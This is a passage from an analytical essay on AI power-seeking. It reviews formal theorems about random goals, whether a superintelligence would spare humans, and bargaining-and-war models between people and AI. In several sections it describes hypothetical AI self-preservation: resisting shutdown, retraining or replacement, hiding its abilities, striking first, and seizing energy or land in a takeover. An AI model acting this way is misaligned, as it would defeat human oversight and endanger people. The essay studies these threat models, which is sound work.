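A defender of the theorems could count only differences that matter. Many goals concern the outside world, and an agent in Dreamland can't affect it, so those goals favour staying out of Dreamland. This is plausible, and I expect most people who worry about AI would find it a better argument than the original. But it relies on an assumption about which goals are likely, and counting relabellings was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

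### Goals an agent might have had

Relabelling also changes what an agent wants, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from this about what a particular agent will do. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of someone who would rather rob her, but Thorstad did not come close to being that person. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most relabellings favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

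An AI that prefers shutdown to harming people might be in the same position. Most relabellings of its goal would favour staying on, but if its training reliably produces the preference for shutdown, those other goals were unlikely to begin with. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour.

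The objection rules out any direct inference from the count of goals to a trained system, but it is less successful as reassurance. Thorstad expects that even with imperfect moral learning and imperfect data, a superintelligence would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but it might well reach that conclusion and not act on it.

### Desires drawn at random

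Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still doesn't find that it would tend to gather resources. His model represents desires as a number for each possible world, where a world is a complete account of how things turn out, including what the agent does along the way. The pi agent might therefore dislike pausing its calculations to seize more computers, even if it would end up with more digits.

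He draws these numbers so that every world has the same average value and is as likely to be a given amount better than that average as the same amount worse. He also draws them independently, so learning how much the agent likes one world gives no information about how much it likes any other.

Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one of two acts. Each act's expected utility is a weighted average of the random numbers, so it is as likely to be above their common average as below it. The difference in expected utility between two acts is therefore as likely to be positive as negative. For example, if the agent must choose between covering the valley with solar panels and leaving it to the farmers, half of all random desires favour the panels.

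If an agent has n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act is better than any one alternative half the time. If it is better than one alternative, it is probably an act the agent likes, so its chance of being better than the next is at least a half.

If one of an agent's three options is to wipe out humanity, a guaranteed minimum chance of 25% that it will do so is appalling. Tarsney similarly argues that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. But the guaranteed minimum falls as the number of options grows, and with 20 options it is about two in a million. The model therefore doesn't provide a general estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

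### Three biases

Gallow finds that random desires favour some kinds of act. For example, if the values of the worlds all follow the same bell curve, random desires favour acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while another could lead to any of a hundred worlds. The uncertain act's expected utility is an average of a hundred random numbers, so it will be close to the middle of the curve. The certain act could be very good or very bad by the agent's standards, so it has a better chance of being the best of several options, and also of being the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts that leave progressively more to chance have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being the best.

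Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will soon choose between a and b, and it can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. The three possible results are a with its present desires, b with its present desires, and a with changed desires. If each is equally likely to be the agent's current favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three, because two of the results require keeping them.

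The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Imagine a game in which an agent sees a new prize every day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent cares only about which one it gets, the first prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it passes up the first prize nine times in ten.

Gallow finds no such bias towards resources, survival, better technology or greater intelligence. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may not be able to predict what it will then choose, so the bias against chance could even make self-improvement less likely. The effect on humans is just as unclear. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back. People also force an agent to make decisions, so it might have fewer choices to make once they were gone.

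An action that gives an agent more choices can also risk its survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with pulling the trigger. Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires would probably pull it, other things being equal. The example also shows how strange random desires are, since hardly any agent people would build is as likely to value a game of Russian roulette as anything else.

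### How many of the best plans need resources

Agents can still tend to gather resources even if any two acts are equally likely to be preferred, when each act is a whole plan with many steps. Whether they do depends on how many of the best plans include a step that gathers resources, rather than on which of two particular plans an agent prefers.

Suppose an agent on an island has ten possible projects, each equally likely to be its favourite. It can do two of them by hand, but the other eight require it to build an engine first. For any two projects, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, just as Gallow proved. But there is an 80% chance that it builds an engine, because eight of the ten projects require one.

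The example doesn't contradict Gallow's mathematics, because the bias he finds towards more choices produces this result. But it makes his conclusion about resources look too strong, because resources often work like the engine. The bias he finds against chance could have the opposite effect if the agent can't predict what the engine will do. Which effect is larger depends on the decision.

Resources can also help without adding choices, by making each action more effective. Suppose an agent has three turns to move a dial that starts at 0, and each turn moves it up or down by one. The dial can finish at −3, −1, 1 or 3. If the agent instead spends its first turn fitting a gear, each of the two remaining turns moves the dial up or down by five, so it can finish at −10, 0 or 10.

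An agent that wants the dial as high or as low as possible installs the gear, but an agent that wants it near 1 doesn't. If we give each of the seven positions an independent random value, the agent's favourite position needs the gear three times in seven, which is less than half the time. So a tool that is obviously useful for goals like calculating pi can look slightly unattractive when we draw goals at random as Gallow does.

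The reason is his condition that the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. Real goals rarely meet this condition. An agent that is delighted with 1,000 paperclips will be about as pleased with 1,001. Dropping the condition doesn't automatically favour resource-seeking, because an agent that wants the dial near 1 also gives similar values to similar worlds. We would have to know how common each type of goal is, which was Sharadin's objection to Bostrom.

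### When more power suits every goal

Tarsney looks for comparisons that hold for any way of choosing goals at random that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goal in advance and leaves out agents that are indifferent to everything. In this model, an agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can pick one and give it a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give its pick a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. The strong position improves the agent's prospects whatever its goal. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is practically certain to choose the stronger position in cases like this. Money, energy and computing power may come close to improving an agent's prospects whatever its goal.

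Such an agent will also take risks to reach the strong position. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, the weak position is worth 0.5 to it and the strong one 0.6. It would accept up to a one-in-six chance of getting an outcome it values at 0, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

But most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A lever lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of the shield and the lever for two kinds of agent.

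| Agent | Shield | Lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Shield |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Lever |

Whether an agent gains more power from being able to prevent bad outcomes or from being able to bring about good ones depends on how easy it is to please. If most AI systems turn out to be easy to please, they will mainly want protection from the few outcomes they dislike, while if most are hard to please, they will want the means to bring about the few they like.

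The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better. An agent with a good chance of getting close to absolute power would be tempted to try, unless it was already doing very well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking it is dangerous, we can conclude much less from the theorems. An agent might also be averse to seeking power, and then we couldn't be certain of its choice from any theorem of this kind.

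Even absolute power needn't come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they instead wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it.

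## Whether a powerful agent would leave humans a share

An agent close to absolute power could take everything people need, but it might leave them a share even if they had nothing to bargain with. It might want so little that it already has enough. It might find plenty elsewhere, since Earth is a tiny part of the universe. Or it might care about people slightly, which could be enough if sparing them meant giving up almost nothing.

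### An agent that wants 32 paperclips

In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them properly. Each check makes it slightly more certain, so it could keep checking forever and keep acquiring resources to do so.

Bostrom adds that the agent would keep checking for mistakes indefinitely only if checking used up nothing it values and no other action had a higher expected utility. Suppose the agent values success at 1, starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and cuts that chance to a tenth with each check. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected utility, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If checking uses up nothing the agent values, it never stops. If each check uses up something worth 0.00001 to the agent, it stops after the third, because a fourth would add only 0.000009.

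A very small downside is therefore enough to stop this agent, but only if the agent cares about it. An electricity bill won't deter an agent that cares about nothing except its 32 paperclips. The agent has to dislike effort or waste, or have some other use for the electricity.

For other goals, more resources always add value, but each addition adds less than the one before, and the total levels off. Suppose two agents each have 10 units of energy and could try to seize 10 more, but would lose everything if they failed. The first values R units at R, so it makes the attempt if its chance of success is above 50%. The second values R units at 100 − 100/R, and values having nothing at 0. It values 10 units at 90 and 20 units at 95, so it needs a chance of about 95%. If both agents had 1,000 units and could try to seize 1,000 more, the first would still need only 50%, while the second would need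 about 99.95%.

The second agent is much safer to live with as long as seizing resources is risky. But if it is certain to succeed and would lose nothing by trying, it takes the extra energy too, because 95 is more than 90.

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red. It could keep adding defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. An agent that wanted the car to be red only until Friday would have no use for defences against aliens who might arrive in a million years. If developers could choose a goal precisely, they could therefore make it safer by limiting how long it lasts as well as how much it requires.

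### Lazy agents and their servants

If a small dislike of effort is enough, developers might try to build lazy AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that a lazy person who could create a hard-working servant would be tempted to do so, to avoid ever working again. A lazy AI might similarly build an AI that wasn't lazy, or rewrite itself. They make the same point about satisficers, agents that accept any plan that is good enough. Building a tireless maximiser is often good enough, so a satisficer could choose it.

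Whether a satisficer would build a maximiser to serve it depends on what it counts as effort. Delegating takes little effort if the satisficer counts only its own work, but much more if it counts all the energy that anyone uses as a result of its decisions, including in the maximiser's factories. Even a satisficer with no objection to building a maximiser has no particular reason to do so if a simpler plan would work.

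Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce the safer kind of laziness. They expect it to produce a surface habit that would disappear as developers pushed the AI to solve problems as hard as curing cancer. They think it is simpler and more stable for a mind to plan by pushing the world in some direction than by pushing a little, but not too hard, and never building anything that pushes harder. This is a prediction about minds that nobody has built, and they base it partly on how earlier attempts to design such agents failed.

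Limited goals may be more useful while AIs are weaker than people. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends that developers consider giving an AI harmless things it wants, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score, which takes almost no resources to provide. Like the second agent in the energy example, an AI that already has most of what it wants has less to gain from a risky attempt to get more. According to the post, this wouldn't keep working once such AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

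### Earth's share of the sunlight

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky responds to people who expect even an unaligned superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so the superintelligence would have to give up that fraction of the energy to leave a gap for our sunlight.

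The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is about $77. He would hardly notice losing $77, but he would still need a reason to send it to you. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on.

Yudkowsky says the comparison refutes only one argument, that superintelligences will leave us alone because there is so much else to take. He also points out that a superintelligence that wanted to keep us alive could do so even in a small solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so about 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, which is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

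Abundance gives an indifferent agent no reason to leave humans anything. But the more resources an agent has, the smaller the fraction it gives up by leaving humans a given amount, which matters a great deal if the agent is even slightly generous.

The argument also assumes that some superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to build one that does. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that tenacity is part of being good at hard problems, just as the chess program Stockfish tries to keep every pawn. Someone could build a version that gave up a pawn or two when it was sure of winning, he says, but it wouldn't be simpler to build.

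Some game-playing programs, however, don't try to maximize their score. The developers of AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, trained it to win by any margin, and it often gave away points when it was comfortably ahead. A bigger win counted no more than a narrow one, yet AlphaGo was still superhuman at Go. So an agent can be highly capable without trying to get every possible point, though a company that profits from each extra point has a reason to train one that does.

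### Starting from Earth

An agent that people build would start on Earth, so it could reach Earth's resources first. Taylor notes in *On Eating the Sun* that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us. The next nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light years away, and a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 42 years to reach it. An agent that wanted resources soon would probably use the Earth and the Sun first, even if it expected to own many galaxies eventually.

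Even an agent with fairly modest goals might not leave humans a share. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only a few solar systems' worth of resources and doesn't see people as rivals. Its work would still begin on Earth, and the most direct way to reach those solar systems would be to use up the materials here first. It could achieve its goals while keeping Earth habitable, but it might not bother if it didn't care about people at all.

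A powerful agent could also kill people without touching anything they own. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares points out that Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun or took it apart. Paul Christiano replied that he thinks pollution from very rapid industrial growth is a more plausible and more important danger.

Waste heat alone could be enough to kill people. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and almost all of it ends up as heat. If an AI's factories ran on nuclear fusion and total power use doubled every year, then in a little over nine years it would reach a tenth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Earth would then have to warm by about 7°C to radiate the extra heat into space, even without additional greenhouse gases. Three years later, the warming would reach about 45°C. An AI could avoid this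 by moving its factories into space before they grew too large, but that might slow it down. How likely it is to spare people therefore depends partly on how much it minds the delay.

### Whether an AI would care a little

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. Most of what the AI could reach would still be there a month later, so he estimates that it would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by sparing people. He argues that when the loss is this small, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". Soares explains in his post what an AI with no concern for people would do, but Christiano thinks the important question is whether an AI would lack that concern entirely.

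Paul Christiano thinks it quite likely that an AI would care about humans at least a little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods they doubt exist. People would also feature prominently in the messy process that shapes an AI's preferences, because they built the AI and it had dealt with them constantly. He has also argued that AI systems learn by imitating people, who are usually at least slightly kind, and that developers reward them for seeming kind. If an AI ends up with many separate preferences, there is a good chance that at least one favours people.

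An AI with a messy mixture of a hundred goals is more likely than an AI with a single goal to want people to survive, because any of those goals could include human survival. For the same reason, it is more likely to have at least one open-ended goal, and so to want unlimited resources.

Soares thinks that making a highly capable AI care about us a tiny bit after it reflects on its values would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. He and Yudkowsky write in *Resources for Chapter 5*, another supplement to their book, that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

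One of Soares's reasons is that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures, and most of them wouldn't leave those creatures as they are. People who want to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, or to rearrange the landscape to suit their own taste. Similarly, Soares expects that an AI interested in something like humans might replace us with a version it liked better. He has also suggested that an AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful would survive.

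Christiano replied that if you try to help some creatures and they plainly hate what you are doing, you try something else. He argued that you don't need a theory of what is ultimately good for them to see that they would rather not die. Soares accepted part of this, and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would change the people alive at the time in some way it preferred, rather than kill them.

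Christiano assumes that an AI's concern would be for existing people and what they want, and that this concern would survive as the AI became more powerful. Soares assumes that a very powerful AI would look for the best possible version of whatever it valued, and that living people would almost never be that version. Evidence from language models supports Christiano's first assumption, because the models do pick up human concerns from human writing. Nobody has yet observed what happens to such a concern in an AI that can redesign itself. Bostrom's pi agent has no concern for people to begin with, so the dispute gives no reason to expect that an agent like that would leave humans a share.

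### Whether a little is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), largely agrees with Christiano about how many resources sparing people would take, but lists several reasons why an AI with a slight concern for people might kill them anyway. It might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that any that slowed down for people would lose much of its share. Or it might never get round to saving them, just as human organisations hardly ever carry out tiny, cheap aims unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

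One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that an agent can care slightly about something without being willing to spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be an entire galaxy, which it could use for many other things.

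Which of them is right depends on whether the value the AI gets from additional resources levels off. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies, has to give up one of them to spare Earth, and cares about people a trillionth as much as it cares about everything else it could achieve. If the value of its main goal is proportional to the number of galaxies, the last galaxy is worth a billionth of the total, which is a thousand times what people are worth to the AI, so it takes Earth. If the value of R galaxies is instead proportional to 1 − 1/R, the last galaxy is worth only about a billionth of a billionth of the total. People are then worth about a million times as much as the galaxy, so the AI spares them.

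So a goal that levels off could protect people from an agent that cares about them very slightly, even though it didn't protect them from an indifferent agent with nothing to lose. Greenblatt adds that an AI might not judge everything by how much matter it ends up with. Most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, however useful it was.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful because of what has happened to chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wishes them harm, yet they are endangered because people also want land and timber. The comparison is worrying, but leaving chimpanzees enough forest would take far more than a billionth of humanity's resources. It is better evidence about a group of AIs in which only some care about people, since the others could destroy our habitat even if the kinder ones objected.

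An AI that cared enough about people to keep them alive might still not preserve much else. Greenblatt suggests that it could let the oceans boil and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only about a trillionth of its resources. The AI might also have other slight preferences about Earth, such as wanting it to be more beautiful or to hold a larger number of intelligent beings than the human population.

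Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took power, about half of all people would die on average, including deaths from the takeover itself, with a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt at first gave a 25% chance that industrial growth alone would kill a large fraction of people. After further thought, Greenblatt raised this to about a 35% chance that it would kill more than half, and gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive.

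Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects about 89% of people to die in such a takeover. Levin thinks an AI is unlikely to care just enough about people to avoid wiping them out but too little to mind killing billions of them by accident. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully compare our survival with the value of distant galaxies, since current systems that defy people have often slipped into confused or malicious behaviour. This is a good objection to relying on how little an AI would lose by sparing us, because an agent that doesn't make the comparison won't notice how small the loss is. Both writers present their percentages only as guesses.

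If people survived only because an AI cared slightly about them, they would have no power over their own future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers this a likely outcome, and expects that people could still live very well on relatively few resources. If an AI left them a billionth of a billion galaxies, they would have one galaxy, far more than they have now, but they would keep it only as long as the AI still cared about them. Christiano and Soares both think it would be a terrible mistake to let an AI take over, even if everyone survived.

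## Whether the two sides would trade or fight

An agent that doesn't care about people might still leave them what they need, if it gets more by trading with them than by robbing them. Two bakeries that want the same flour usually buy it from the miller rather than fight over it, and the one with more use for the flour buys more. In the example of the desert data centre, the pi agent preferred to work for the farmers once guards had made their valley hard to seize. Wanting the same resources leads to a fight only if one side expects to gain more by taking them than by buying them, or if the two sides can't find a bargain that both would keep.

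### What people could sell to a better worker

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the standard economic explanation of why machines might still trade with people even if they did everything better. In their example, a lawyer called Alice earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice would to prepare one.

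Trading two goods can benefit both sides even when one side is better at producing both. Suppose the pi agent and a human technician can each repair computers or make doses of medicine.

| | Repairs per hour | Doses per hour | Doses given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Technician | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose they agree to trade five doses for each repair. The technician works for an hour and gets five doses, whereas she could have made only two herself in that time. The agent makes the five doses in three minutes and avoids a repair that would have taken it six, leaving it three more minutes to calculate pi. Both would still gain if the agent became a hundred times faster at everything. The agent would save only a hundredth as much time, but it could calculate just as many extra digits in that time.

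Alice is short of time, so she hires Betty. A program can copy itself and do many jobs at once, so Salib and Goldstein expect an AI to run short of chips or energy rather than time. Whether the AI would trade with humans or fight them depends heavily on which resource it lacks.

### When taking beats trading

The example shows that the agent does better by trading with the technician than by leaving her alone, but the agent could also take the land that feeds her.

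If the technician works eight hours a day, she saves the agent 24 minutes of machine time. Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland. If that land receives 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre per day, the figure Benson-Tilsen and Soares use, solar panels that captured a fifth of the energy would supply about 46 kilowatts around the clock. If the agent's machine needs 100 kilowatts, the panels could run a second machine for about 11 hours a day. The agent would therefore gain more by taking the land that feeds the technician than by trading with her, unless she were almost 28 times as productive.

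This calculation assumes that the agent is short of energy. If it already has more electricity than its chips can use, it gains nothing from the field but still benefits from the 24 minutes. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI in this position that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. People don't need advanced chips to survive, so the AI could hire them to look after its computers in exchange for energy or vaccine formulas. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

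They add that a more powerful AI might be less likely to run short of energy, because it could build fusion reactors. That could be true for some time, but the AI could also build more chip factories, and the new chips would need electricity, space and cooling. An agent with an open-ended goal would probably run short of energy again eventually.

Even a trade that benefits both sides may not earn one of them enough to live on. Working horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after tractors became cheap, but their work was no longer worth the price of their feed. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people own land and could live on the rent, but only for as long as the agent respected their ownership.

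### What each side could expect from a war

An agent that tries to take people's land may have to fight for it. Wars destroy things the two sides could have shared, so in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why the sides don't agree in advance on a division that both would prefer.

Suppose two states are arguing over $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and which each has a 50% chance of winning. Each state can therefore expect $30 from fighting, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off.

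The same reasoning works for people and an AI. Suppose the total resources are 1 and the AI's chance of winning a war is *p*. If the war would use up *a* for the AI and *h* for people, the AI can expect *p* − *a* from fighting and people can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h* to fighting. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and *a* and *h* are both 0.1, the AI expects 0.5 from fighting and people expect 0.3, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7.

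This result assumes that the two sides agree about p, that they can divide what they are arguing about, and that neither would rather gamble on getting everything than take a guaranteed share of the same average value. Fearon thinks these assumptions are fairly weak for states.

But even if a deal is always possible, it may be a bad one for humans. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose only 1% of the total resources by fighting, it won't accept less than 98% of them. If the resources were the Earth's land, people could keep at most 2% of it, an area slightly smaller than India. With a 99.99% chance of winning and a loss of only 0.01%, the AI would leave eight billion people at most an area about the size of Belgium.

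People could improve their bargaining position by ensuring that a war would destroy something the AI valued. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. If this raised the AI's losses in a war from 0.01 to 0.2, an AI with a 99% chance of winning would accept a share as low as 0.79, so people could keep up to 0.21. The threat would not work against an AI that could disable the system first.

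Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, limits the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He compares people facing a much stronger AI to ants whose hill somebody steps on. The person loses so little by stepping on it that the ants have nothing to bargain with.

### Why a deal might fail

Even when both sides have something to lose, they may disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, if both states were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from a war and refuse any smaller share of the $100. They could try to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

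Goldstein thinks people and AIs would be especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. An AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win, nobody has fought an AI before, and people can't read an AI's plans from its code. People might also be overconfident because they had only known AIs as obedient tools. It can also be difficult for an AI to prove its strength, because showing how it could shut down the power grid would also show engineers which flaw to repair.

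A deal can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose people and an AI divide resources worth 1 this year and another 1 next year. A war this year would decide who gets the resources in both years, and would take 0.2 from each side. People have a 70% chance of winning now, so they expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 from a war. The AI expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4. Both would do better under a deal that gave people 0.7 each year and the AI 0.3.

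But by next year the AI will be stronger. It will have a 95% chance of winning a war that would take 0.1 from it, so it will refuse any share below 0.85. Even if it lets people have everything this year, they can expect no more than 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 over the two years. That is less than the 1.2 they can expect from attacking now, so they attack.

Fearon argues that growing power leads to a war like this only when promises can't be enforced. The AI would gladly promise to accept 0.3 next year, but nothing would hold it to that. A smaller shift in power would also leave room for a deal. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50%, it would settle for 0.4 next year, and people could get up to 1.6 over the two years. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in ability, which might come from training larger models or from AIs improving themselves.

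People might be able to attack early just by switching off a program. They would lose much less this way than states lose in a war, so an AI that expects to be switched off has a reason to hide its abilities or act first. The two sides could try to negotiate over the off switch, but agreeing to have one would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, and agreeing to remove it would do the same to people. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the hill can use it to demand more.

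Bostrom suggests that an agent could make promise-keeping a final goal and let others inspect its code. This would solve the problem if people could check the result, but they can't yet read a trained network well enough to know whether it will keep a promise once it becomes much stronger.

If fighting broke out, it might also be hard to contain. Enemies have sometimes limited a war without signing an agreement, by stopping at a coastline or sparing civilians. Goldstein argues that this depends on both sides having similar things to spare. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so it isn't obvious what people could spare in return for the AI sparing their cities. One of his suggestions is to give AIs some territory.

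### Giving AIs the right to trade

The law currently treats AI systems as property, so they can own nothing and their owners can delete or retrain them at will. Salib and Goldstein think this makes a war more likely. A company whose AI shares 40% of its aims would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to replace the first. If the AI resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to disempower all humans.

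They model the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever people do, the AI gets more by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

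A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. Such a right would benefit AIs at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it, and AIs would know that.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Companies already have similar rights. An AI could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. In their model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. Peace then becomes the best choice for each side, as long as it expects the other to keep trading. If either side expects an attack, it should still attack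 first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs were still weak, to show that people meant to cooperate.

The rights would also make legal penalties more effective, because an AI with savings and customers could lose them. Threatening to punish an AI that already expects deletion achieves little. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to enforce bans on AIs buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, since an AI that could rely on a huge number of copies might no longer need peace.

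Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Other research found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In both cases, the groups could hurt each other and had much the same needs, so the findings are weaker evidence about an agent that could replace its trading partners with machines.

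Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of their model, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to the agent than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. This may not matter much in practice, because an agent that made thousands of trades a day would value each one almost as much as the one before.

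More importantly, in the model, the winner of a war gains only once, while traders gain forever. In reality, an agent that seizes a power station can use it every year. Suppose an agent gets 3 a day from trading with people but could get 4 a day by using their land itself. The extra 1 a day will eventually exceed whatever it loses in the war. More trades can't make peace the better choice for a patient agent in this position, just as the technician's repairs couldn't make up for her field.

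Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it had little to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." They expect rights to help with AIs of intermediate power, a range they think could be very wide.

One objection to giving AIs rights is that an AI with property could use it to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, AIs of intermediate power would almost certainly fight people anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the war. But a delay could be disastrous if it made people much less likely to win. If, for example, they had a 50% chance of winning now and only a 1% chance later, granting rights would improve their prospects only if it had about an even chance or better of bringing a lasting peace.

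That comparison also assumes war is the alternative. People might be able to keep an AI under control without giving it rights, or decide not to build one they couldn't control. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is most persuasive if somebody has already built such an AI and nobody can safely switch it off.

### The comparison with states

States compete for land, money and influence, but most don't try to destroy neighboring rivals. The philosopher Rory Svarc uses this example to answer Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who listed reasons to doubt that people could align extremely powerful AIs. A state can seek power and still place some value on the lives of people in other countries. Similarly, an AI could want power, but not enough to wipe anyone out for it.

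Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with this argument but give two reasons why it might not apply to AI. First, states are restrained partly by what their rivals could do to them, and people may be unable to threaten a superintelligence. Second, Cappelen and colleagues are considering a period of thousands of years, in which they think states themselves might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

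The first reason is convincing because it follows from the bargaining model. An AI with a 60% chance of winning has to offer people a good deal, while one with a 99.99% chance doesn't. When states conquered much weaker peoples, those that wanted workers and taxes had a reason to keep the inhabitants alive, but those that wanted empty land often drove them out or killed them. An AI that wanted people's land but not their work would be more like the second group.

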